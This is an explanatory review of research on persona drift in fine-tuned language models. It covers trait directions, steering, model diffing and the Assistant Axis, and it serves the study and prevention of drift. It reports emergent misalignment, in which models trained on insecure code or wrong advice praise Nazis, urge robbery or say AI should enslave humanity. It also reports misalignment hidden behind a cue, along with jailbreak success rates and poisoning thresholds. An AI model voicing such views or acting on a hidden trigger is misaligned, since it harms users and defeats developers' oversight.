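# Tracking and Preventing Persona Drift During Fine-Tuning

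## What is an assistant persona, and what does it mean for fine-tuning to shift it?

Persona drift is a change in a language model's character caused by further training. A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots built from one tend to answer in a consistent character that is polite, helpful and unwilling to assist with crimes. This character, including its traits and values, is called the assistant persona. Many organisations fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further for their own purposes, such as legal research or customer service. Fine-tuning changes the same internal numbers that produce the model's behaviour on other tasks, so training on one narrow task can alter its answers on unrelated subjects.

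Developers test a model for harmful traits before releasing it, but the tested version may not stay in use for long. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that providers update models without changing their names and that businesses fine-tune them for specialised work. Researchers look for the resulting drift by examining the model's internal state and grading its answers. They have also developed training methods that limit the drift, though with different trade-offs.

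### Many characters, then one

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text that includes books, news, code and forum threads. The resulting base model has no default character. To predict a text well, it has to imitate whoever wrote it and whoever appears in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them knows and wants. The paper calls a character that a model can simulate in this way a persona.

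Base models are awkward to use as tools. In an example from *The many masks LLMs wear*, an article in the Understanding AI newsletter, someone who types "What's the capital of France?" may get back more questions about Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common on the internet. If the user formats the same question as a dialogue, with one label for the user and another for an assistant, the most likely continuation is an answer. Early assistants relied on little more than this format. In one version that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request.

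Post-training builds the assistant into the model itself. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI first trained a base model on sample chats that people had written, then hired 40 contractors to rank the model's replies and trained it towards the kind they preferred, according to Understanding AI. Developers later specified the character more closely. Anthropic added a stage of "character training" with Claude 3 in 2024. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* quotes Anthropic's description of the process, in which researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

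Marks and colleagues claim that a model learns many characters in pretraining and that these remain after post-training, which selects and refines one of them. The traits of that one persona largely determine how the finished model answers. This account also predicts the effect of any later training. If a developer trains the model to give reply *y* to request *x*, the assistant should become more like the sort of character who would say *y* in response to *x*. Each example therefore provides evidence about the assistant's character in addition to teaching its content.

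Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. Anthropic's *persona selection model* announcement adds that it might become less accurate over time, because post-training grew substantially during 2025 and models with longer post-training may come to resemble simulated characters less.

### What training changes, and how researchers look at it

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts them using examples that each pair a request with a reply, making that reply more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. Each score is a single number, so it carries far less information than a written reply.

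Adjusting every weight is expensive, and many of the experiments on drift use low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. The original weights stay frozen, and training fits a small correction that is added to them. For a weight matrix *W* the corrected version is

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*) · *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices, *r* (the rank) is their shared narrow dimension and α sets the strength of the correction. With 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 32, the correction has about 262,000 trainable numbers against nearly 17 million in the full matrix. Small as that is, it is enough to change a model's character. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used rank 32 and α = 64, matching the settings of the best-known experiment on the subject, which comes up below. Their training runs lasted about 40 steps, and they saved a copy of the model every five. Such a saved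 copy is a checkpoint, and a series of them lets a researcher find out when in training a change set in.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next, activations depend on the text. Comparing activations on the same text before and after fine-tuning shows how training changed the model's internal processing, sometimes before the change is visible in its answers.

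Activations can also be used to test whether the characters exist before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports such a test on copies of OLMo-3 7B, a base model, saved early in pretraining. After 8.4 billion tokens, the method found no usable pattern in the activations for the trait "evil". After 12.6 billion it found one, and adding that pattern to the activations raised the score for evil in the model's text by 9.7 points. The effect was not statistically significant at 21 billion tokens, but at 29.4 billion it was 20.4 points. Nobody had yet trained this model to be an assistant, so at least one unpleasant character was available before post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the main ways in which characters differ inside one finished model were nearly identical in its base version.

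There are usually too many answers for people to grade, so most studies use a judge, a second language model that scores each answer against a written rubric. Judges agree with their own earlier scores more than with other judges' scores. When Schreiber and Goldstein had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the same answers again, 94% of the scores were identical, but its agreement with a different judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was only moderate (0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). Rates of bad behaviour from studies with different judges are therefore hard to compare directly.

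### Drift is a difference from a reference model

Persona drift is the change in a model's persona relative to a reference model. If *s* is a score for some trait, *M*₀ the reference model and *M*ₖ the checkpoint after *k* steps of training, then the drift in that trait is *s*(*M*ₖ) − *s*(*M*₀). *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies this comparison to activations. It defines seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking, on the model before fine-tuning, and records at every checkpoint how far the model has moved on each.

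Drift is usually measured against the model just before fine-tuning, but other references can also make sense. Schreiber and Goldstein train two copies of each model, one on code with security holes and one on secure code, and use the second as the reference. Almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little, and subtracting the second copy's result from the first's removes that part, leaving the effect of the insecure code. A user who wants to know whether a model has changed at all needs to compare it with the model before fine-tuning. The two references can give quite different drift figures for the same checkpoint.

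Small differences between models may not be real drift. Kaplan imagines a study in which the share of harmful answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. Two runs of the same unchanged model might differ by that much, because models answer differently each time and judges make mistakes. He suggests first comparing the reference model with itself to measure how much apparent drift comes from this noise. Much ordinary fine-tuning may not produce shifts far above that level. *Objective Matters* (2026) reports that when a small Llama model was trained on school mathematics, most shifts in traits such as narcissism and psychopathy were statistically indistinguishable from zero at small and medium amounts of training.

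Drift is not bad in itself, since a company may fine-tune a model specifically to change its tone. But unwanted changes can come with the wanted ones. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, rewrote each reply in a warmer style with the same content, and fine-tuned five models on the result. The models became warmer but also made more mistakes. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 4.9 on trivia, and 7.4 on average across four tests. (The abstract gives 10 to 30 points, well above that average.) When the user stated a false belief in the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the originals.

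Two checks make it likely that warmth itself was responsible. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, terse style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did, so their safety training had not broken down in general. A search for malice alone would therefore have missed the damage. Anyone who fine-tunes a model has to decide which traits are allowed to change, and then measure the others too.

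A persona can also shift within one long conversation while the weights stay fixed. Lu and colleagues observed this in emotional and philosophical conversations of up to 15 turns, and *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports it in long coding sessions. Both call it persona drift, but from here on the term refers only to shifts caused by changes to the weights.

### The insecure-code experiment

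Much of the current interest in drift stems from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with Python programming and the assistant replied with code that contained a security vulnerability. The user had not asked for the vulnerability, and the assistant did not warn about it. Nothing in the data mentioned violence, politics or AI's place in the world.

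The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. The best known are eight open-ended ones, including how to make a quick buck, what the model would ask for if it had one wish, and what it thinks of women and men. In some answers, the model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or said that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data.

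The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on the eight questions, but the team had picked those questions afterwards because they showed the effect well. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate of the model's general behavior, but even 6% is high for a model whose training data contained nothing worse than faulty code.

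Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result on GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a stricter grader, which counted an answer only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical, and not if the model merely expressed a wish for more power. They also got the effect from other kinds of bad training data. The effect is less dependable in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code training twice on each of 12 open models, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant effect both times. Both have more than 200 billion parameters (weights). Training on insecure code can therefore change a model's whole character, but it did not do so reliably in most of the models they tried.

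The original experiment had two controls. In the first, the researchers trained models on secure code written in reply to the same requests. These models did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. In the second, the researchers kept the insecure replies unchanged but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned either.

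Both models had learned to write the same bad code, so the code alone cannot explain the difference, but the persona account can. Someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program is probably careless or malicious, while someone who writes one because a teacher asked for it is being helpful. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. Kaplan adopts a rival reading, that harmful fine-tuning mostly erodes the good behaviour earlier training put there and adds little that is new. Wang and colleagues found some evidence against a simple version of this reading. When they ran supervised fine-tuning on a copy of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one.

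Later work showed that the teaching control can fail when the prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained the newer GPT-4.1 on the same teaching data. Its rate of misaligned answers on the eight standard questions was near zero, as in the original experiment. They then wrapped each question in a few words that resembled the training data, saying that the user was preparing materials for a class and that the request was for legitimate purposes only. The rate rose to 7.1%. Copies of GPT-4.1 trained on sound code stayed near zero under the same wrapping, so the added words alone did not cause the increase. The bad character had apparently become tied to a cue that the standard questions lacked. The control still holds for GPT-4o, the model used in the original experiment, which gave only 0.3% misaligned answers to the wrapped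 questions.

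## How can a character trait be measured inside a model?

A model can do well on the standard questions and still have a bad character that only appears after a particular cue, as GPT-4.1 did in the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues. Grading answers can therefore miss drift. Researchers also look at activations, and most of this work relies on the observation that a model's activations on text that shows a trait tend to differ in a consistent way from its activations on text that lacks it.

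An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a consistent difference between two groups of points is a direction in that space. When the difference corresponds to a character trait, researchers call the direction a trait direction or persona vector. For example, they can measure how far a model's activations lie along a sycophancy direction before and after fine-tuning.

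### Extracting a trait direction

The usual method is to have a model act out a trait and then its opposite, and take the difference between the two. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues do this for seven traits in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. For each trait, they write ten system prompts (instructions placed ahead of a conversation), five calling for the trait and five for its opposite. For harmlessness, one prompt describes an assistant that refuses requests that could cause harm, and an opposing prompt describes one that will help with anything and ignores ethics.

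Each prompt goes with the same 30 questions, among them "Is it ever okay to lie?" and "Should I invest all my savings in cryptocurrency?" This gives 150 inputs on each side. The researchers run them all through the model, record one activation for each at a chosen layer, and average the two groups separately. Since both groups contain the same questions, subtracting one average from the other removes most of what the questions contributed and leaves mainly the effect of the opposed instructions. Finally, they divide the difference by its own length:

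*d* = (*m*⁺ − *m*⁻) / ‖*m*⁺ − *m*⁻‖

Here *m*⁺ and *m*⁻ are the two averages, and the double bars mean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Every trait direction then has length 1, so a difference between the numbers for two traits reflects the model's position rather than the length of the arrows.

Nghiem and colleagues extract the directions once, from the reference model, and keep them fixed. To score a checkpoint they drop the trait instructions and run 115 neutral prompts through it, on subjects such as software design, loneliness and favourite music. If *a*ₖ is the average activation at checkpoint *k*, the model's score on the trait is its projection onto *d*, and the drift follows by subtraction:

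*s*(*M*ₖ) = *a*ₖ · *d*

drift = *s*(*M*ₖ) − *s*(*M*₀) = (*a*ₖ − *a*₀) · *d*

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

As a simplified example, suppose each activation has three numbers, and the average is (5, 1, 4) under the prompts for power-seeking and (3, 2, 2) under the opposing prompts. The difference is (2, −1, 2) and its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so the trait direction is (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). Suppose the reference model's average on neutral prompts is (3, 3, 3) and fine-tuning moves it to (4, 1, 4). The projection onto the trait direction is (6 − 3 + 6)/3 = 3 before fine-tuning and (8 − 1 + 8)/3 = 5 after, so the model has drifted by 2 towards power-seeking.

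If fine-tuning had instead moved the average to (4, 5, 3), the projection would still be (8 − 5 + 6)/3 = 3. The activation would have moved almost as far as before (2.2 units compared with 2.4), but at right angles to the trait direction, so the measured drift would be zero. Because a projection measures only change along one direction, anyone who measures one trait can miss a large change in another.

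Raw scores are also hard to compare between models because the typical length of an activation varies by a factor of about 80 across the four models in the study. Nghiem and colleagues therefore divide the drift by the length of the reference model's average activation. In the example, that length is 5.2, so the drift becomes 0.38.

### Before the answer or during it

Nghiem and colleagues read the activation at the last input token, just before the model starts to write. The persona vector method, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses activations from the answers instead. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) restates its steps. A prompted model writes answers in character and out of character, and a judge throws out those that do not fit. The researchers then run the model under study on the remaining answers, average its activations over all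 response tokens in each group, and subtract one average from the other. This gives one vector per layer, which they do not rescale to length 1.

The main advantage of this version is that a judge has checked every answer in the "evil" group for evil, whereas the last input token only reflects the model's state after an instruction it may be about to refuse. However, this version requires generating and grading many answers, and averages over a whole answer also pick up its wording and style. The method can also fail on traits a model will not express at all. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models, reports that a direction could still be recovered in such a case by taking it from a related fine-tuned variant that would express the trait.

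There is little direct evidence on which version measures drift better. Nghiem and colleagues tried a response-based "evil" direction as an alarm for misaligned checkpoints. It gave false alarms on 25.5% of the safe checkpoints, compared with 2.0% for their seven traits. However, the two methods differed in the number of traits as well as the tokens, so we can't tell which caused the gap in false alarms.

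### Steering as a causal test

A direction can separate two groups of text without having any influence on what the model writes. The harmful system prompts might contain more negations than the harmless ones, for instance, and the difference of the averages would then partly be a direction for negation. Steering tests for this. While the model generates an answer, researchers add a multiple of the direction to its activations at one layer,

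*h* ← *h* + α*v*

and check whether the trait becomes stronger. Grant and colleagues measure this with 20 open-ended questions and ten answers to each, which GPT-4.1-mini scores from 0 to 100 against a description of the trait.

If the strength α is too large, the text becomes incoherent. The effect of α also depends on the length of the model's activation vectors. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues therefore scale the added vector to a fixed fraction of the typical activation length, which lets them compare checkpoints whose activations differ greatly in length.

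Many researchers also use steering to choose the layer. Nghiem and colleagues extracted directions at several layers and steered with each on 20 new prompts, using the greatest strength that kept at least 90% of answers coherent at every layer. GPT-5-mini then compared steered answers with unsteered ones without being told which was which. Each pair earned 1 point if the steered answer showed the expected change, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for the reverse. Layer 14 was best for Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the researchers chose layer 16 (0.561) even though layer 14 scored slightly higher (0.589), because layer 14 produced more incoherent text.

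Steering that did nothing would score about 0.5 on this scale. Llama's 0.689 is clearly above that, but Mistral 7B reached only 0.521, with a 95% interval from 0.473 to 0.568. The seven directions may therefore have had little influence on Mistral's answers on average, even at its best layer. They could still be useful for detecting drift in Mistral, because a direction can track a trait without causing it.

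Even when pushing a model along a direction can strongly produce the trait, fine-tuning may have produced it by some other route. A stricter test also pushes the fine-tuned model in the opposite direction and checks whether the bad behaviour recedes. OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment included both tests, and it did not start with a list of traits.

### Model diffing and the toxic persona

Someone who fine-tunes a model on insecure code has no particular reason to measure sarcasm. A sparse autoencoder helps with this problem by learning directions from activations without labels. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum,

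*a* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*w*₁ + *z*₂*w*₂ + *z*₃*w*₃ + …

in which *b* is a constant and the *w*'s are a large, fixed collection of directions. Training pushes it to reconstruct the activation accurately with only a few nonzero *z*'s at a time. Each direction with its coefficient is called a latent, and many latents turn out to correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, using the model's middle layer. They then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice, a procedure known as model diffing. It has four steps:

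1. Run 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers through both models, and compute how much each latent's average activation changed.
2. Rank the latents by how much they increased, averaged over nine misaligned models. The team kept the top 1,000.
3. Steer with each of these. The latents that matter should make the original model misaligned when added and make the fine-tuned models better behaved when subtracted. After adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, the team kept ten.
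4. Interpret each remaining latent by reading the documents that activate it most.

The table lists the ten latents, starting with the one that most strongly controlled misalignment. The numbers are their ranks from the second step.

| Latent | Label | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| 89 | Sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends reckless or unethical schemes |
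| 31 | Sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic tone in reported speech |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Fan fiction and comic question-and-answer banter |
| 340 | "What not to do" | The opposite of common sense, told sarcastically |
| 274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from various franchises |
| 401 | Miscellaneous fiction | Narration in mixed genres |
| 249 | Understatement | Events played down in stories |
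| 269 | Scathing review | Snide reviews of entertainment and experiences |
| 573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue |

Nine latents increased more than the toxic persona latent, and none of them is in the table. A large increase after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence of causation on its own, and most of the causal evidence came from the steering step.

The toxic persona latent is most active on lines spoken by morally questionable characters. It is also active on role-play jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by telling it to play a role. Adding the latent to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a cartoon villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Its average activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The latent came from pretraining data,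 and fine-tuning on bad code or bad car-repair advice made it more active, which supports the persona account.

The other latents suggest that emergent misalignment is more than one trait. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with the sarcasm and satire latent did cause factual errors. Obviously wrong advice in the training data activated the sarcasm latents, and subtly wrong advice activated the understatement latent. Wang and colleagues call these links only suggestive, and the comparison between obviously and subtly wrong advice used one trained model per dataset.

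They also acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew what the bad behaviour looked like and had prompts that brought it out. To find out how much this mattered, they repeated the first step on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, so someone reading the list might have noticed them. However, the steering step still requires a known behaviour to grade.

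A rise in a latent can also be misinterpreted, because it may have a mundane cause such as a change in formatting. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies one fixed sparse autoencoder to all checkpoints and measures a latent's drift as its average activation at the end of training minus that at the start. To check for mundane causes, the study then identifies the generated tokens that activate the latent most strongly. If these are mostly line breaks or the marks that enclose formulas, the rise probably reflects the layout of the answers.

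### The Assistant Axis

Another approach is to measure how far a model is from its usual character, whatever it may be turning into. Lu and colleagues built this measure from 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions and collected 1,200 answers. A judge marked whether the model had fully taken on the role, partly taken it on while still calling itself an AI, or ignored it. They then averaged the activations over the response tokens to get one vector for each role, or two if the role had enough full and enough partial answers.

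The team then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. In all three models they tested (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), roles such as bard, ghost and trickster lay at one end of the first component, and evaluator, reviewer and consultant lay at the other. The model's ordinary answers, given without any role, lay almost at the evaluator end of the range on this component, but well inside the range on the next nine.

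The Assistant Axis itself comes from a simple subtraction:

Assistant Axis = (average activation of the default Assistant) − (average of the fully played roles)

It points in much the same direction as the first component. Their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two directions after scaling both to length 1, was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. A value of 1 means the directions are identical, 0 means they are at right angles and −1 means they are opposite. Lu and colleagues recommend using the subtraction on other models, because the first component in those models might be something else.

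Steering a model along the axis changes its behaviour. Told to act as a debugger and asked for its name, Qwen 3 normally answered that it was Qwen. When the researchers steered it away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering the models towards the Assistant end made them more resistant to jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time.

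Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention that acts only when a model strays. If the projection falls below a threshold τ, they add just enough of the axis to bring it back:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

With the best settings for Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

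The axis measures how far a model has moved from the Assistant, but not whether its new character is bad. The angel and demon roles lay about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across many roles, position on the axis correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). The axis could also miss a bad change, since a fine-tuned model that flatters its users more but otherwise behaves like an assistant might barely move along it. The axis is therefore best used together with directions for particular traits.

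All three were open models. The Decoder, an AI news site, points out that none was a frontier model, so the results may not carry over to commercial chatbots.

### Trait directions form early in pretraining

There is good evidence that many character directions exist long before fine-tuning, so directions taken from the reference model can help track the characters that fine-tuning brings out. When Lu and colleagues applied the Assistant Axis to base models, it already had a related meaning. When steered towards the Assistant end, a base model given the opening words "My job is to" more often described a therapist or consultant, and less often someone with a religious or spiritual purpose.

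Moskvoretskii and colleagues found the early direction for evil in OLMo-3 when they extracted directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 checkpoints of the 7B model. A base model does not reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex in the third person and asked what Alex would do in situations such as finding a neighbour's wallet. The first usable directions appeared within 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, because the method only works once a model can write coherent text in character.

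The four traits developed at different rates. The direction for humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining, unlike the direction for evil. The team suggests that humour requires skills the base model was still acquiring. In a second model, Apertus-8B, directions were present at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

Directions from early checkpoints could also steer the finished OLMo-3 assistant, although post-training weakened the effect of some. For evil and sycophancy, the weakening came mainly from direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Results for Apertus were less consistent, and directions for evil from checkpoints before 13 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on its finished assistant.

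The earliest OLMo-3 directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, an angle of more than 70 degrees. This is still far above chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. But it means that a direction can steer a trait successfully even if it poorly matches the one the model uses later. Steering can compensate for a poor match with a stronger push, but projection can't, so an early direction with a similarity of 0.3 would register only 30% of a movement along the later one.

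### How far the readings can be trusted

Trait directions overlap, so a shift in one trait often appears as a shift in others. Among Nghiem and colleagues' seven directions, the average similarity between pairs, ignoring sign, ranged from 0.24 in Qwen to 0.42 in Gemma. Honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) tended to point the same way, while sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence tended to point the opposite way. One pair in Gemma had a similarity of −0.66, so a shift of 1 along either direction would appear as a shift of −0.66 along the other. If a model measures as less honest, less harmless and more power-seeking, all three results may therefore reflect a single change.

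Overlap explains only part of this, though. Across 48 fine-tuning runs, one combination of the seven traits accounted for 78.6% of the variation in drift, and still accounted for 56.9% after correcting for the overlap. When Nghiem and colleagues analysed the raw activations without using any trait directions, a single direction accounted for 37% to 78% of the variation, depending on the model, far more than random movements of the same size would. Fine-tuning seems to move models along a few shared directions, but the trait names should not be taken too literally.

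The choice and wording of prompts also affect the extracted directions. When Nghiem and colleagues used random subsets of three prompts per side instead of five, the new directions had an average similarity of 0.94 with the originals. When they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase all the prompts, the average was 0.88. Both averages are high, but the lowest similarities were 0.68 and 0.65, both for power-seeking. Developers who compare drift scores over several months should keep the prompts the same.

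A direction can also depend on the task it came from. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, extracted vectors for 36 writing styles from short questions and used them to steer two models as they wrote summaries and emails. Formal tone, bullet points and capital letters for emphasis were among the easiest styles to produce on the original questions, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. Many vectors lost much of their effect on the new tasks, particularly summaries. A few had a stronger effect, including the vector for tweet style, which made that style much more pronounced.

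Some of this loss may come from how the study measured it. Subbiah and colleagues tuned each vector's layer and strength on the original questions, and they graded the two kinds of task with different judges on different scales. The traits they tested were also stylistic, and a character trait such as dishonesty might transfer better. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that evil transferred reasonably well in a base model. A direction they extracted from character descriptions raised the evil score by 11 points on other descriptions, 21 on dialogue and 7 on narration. A developer could reduce the risk of poor transfer by adding prompts from the model's real work to the neutral ones and checking whether both kinds give similar drift scores.

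Directions are also hard to combine. Subbiah and colleagues tried several ways of applying up to four at once, and with every method the traits became weaker as more directions were added. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) offers an explanation. Researchers fit each direction on activations from an unsteered model, but steering at an early layer changes the activations at all later ones, so a direction fitted for a later layer may no longer match its trait there.

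Fine-tuning changes activations too, so the same reasoning applies to drift. In the three-number example, suppose fine-tuning changes the model's direction for power-seeking from (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) to (⅔, ⅔, ⅓). A shift of 3 units along the new direction is (2, 2, 1), and its projection onto the old one is (4 − 2 + 2)/3, or about 1.3. Measuring along the old direction would understate the change by more than half.

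It is unclear how often this happens. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that raw activations remained closely aligned with the originals even after substantial fine-tuning, although training disrupted some sparse autoencoder latents. This is only mildly reassuring, because one trait can shift considerably while overall alignment stays close. In the worked example, the average activations (3, 3, 3) and (4, 1, 4) have a cosine similarity of 0.90 despite the drift between them. The directions themselves can also move over longer training. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) found that the directions of latents kept changing after their meanings had formed, settling only late in training.

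Most experiments on drift use short fine-tuning runs, where fixed directions are probably adequate. For longer training, Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers may need crosscoders, which learn one shared set of latents from both versions of a model. A simpler check is to extract each trait's direction again from the fine-tuned model and compute its similarity to the old one. If the similarity is low, the drift score for that trait is unreliable, and the developer should compare the two models' answers before drawing conclusions from the score.

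## Which training data change a model's character, and why?

Once researchers can measure drift, they can vary the training data to see what causes it. The insecure-code experiment left open whether the effect was specific to code, so Wang and colleagues made similar data on eight other subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions and three sets of answers, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail and were harder to spot.

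The team fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on these sets. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The effect was about equally strong in all eight subjects, and stronger than for insecure code. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to how they generated the data, not to code itself. Models trained on code also tend to reply with code, which the grader does not count as misaligned.

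Training on subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd or satirical replies, which the grader excluded as incoherent. Even if both kinds are equally harmful, subtle errors are the bigger practical problem because someone checking a dataset is more likely to miss them.

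The kind of misbehaviour also depended on the data, and a single misalignment rate does not show this difference. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated someone's privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

### How much wrong data it takes

A company's fine-tuning data is usually mostly correct, with some errors. Wang and colleagues imitated this by mixing correct and wrong answers, keeping the total at 6,000 and varying only the share that was wrong. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples (1,500) were wrong. With insecure code, it appeared only at 75%, and even then it was mild.

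These figures are not safe limits. The team cites research on data poisoning in which attackers changed a model's behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data. In both subjects, the toxic persona latent had already become substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad, even though the models still gave no misaligned answers to the test questions.

### How far a trait spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how the spread of a trait relates to what the model learned in training, which misalignment rates on general questions don't show. They trained five models on unsafe answers about medicine or extreme sports, and on sycophantic answers about law or medicine. Then they counted how often each model showed the trait in the subject it had trained on and in other subjects, such as cooking and home repairs.

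The two rates turned out to be closely linked. If *p* is the rate in the training subject and *q* the rate in another subject, then

Φ⁻¹(*q*) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ (the probit) converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how strongly the trait carries over from the training subject to another subject. With a slope of 0.5, raising the rate in the training subject from 50% to 84% might raise the rate in the other subject from 16% to 31%.

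For each pair of subjects, one line fitted all five models well, with an R² of at least 0.9 in 14 pairs (1 would be a perfect fit). Predictions were less accurate for models left out of the fitting, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. A developer could therefore make a rough forecast for a new model but should still test it.

The traits differed in how easily they spread. Models trained to flatter users about legal matters generally flattered them about as often on subjects outside the training data. Unsafe advice spread less completely. From extreme sports to medicine, for example, most models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66, and OLMo-3's was only 0.16. So a harmful trait does not always spread to a model's whole character, and sycophancy may spread further even though it may look like a milder fault.

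Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line. Weaker training reduced the spread, but mainly because the models learned less of the trait. The choice of which layers to train had a larger effect on unsafe advice, where training only the last three layers gave a lower slope than training only the first three in all ten pairs of subjects. This choice made little difference for sycophancy.

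### Rewarding wrong answers

Fine-tuning a model on prewritten wrong answers may not show that it infers a bad character from the errors. The answers came from a model that researchers had told to be wrong, and their wording might have carried traces of that model's bad character, which the fine-tuned model could have copied. Reinforcement learning avoids most of this problem because the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each.

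Wang and colleagues ran this test on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used four subjects (code, health, law and car maintenance), with one grader that rewarded accurate answers and another that rewarded inaccurate ones. The models rewarded for inaccuracy became more misaligned as training went on. They also became less coherent, so the team reported the last checkpoint at which no more than 5% of answers were incoherent. Misalignment at that checkpoint was still significant in several subjects.

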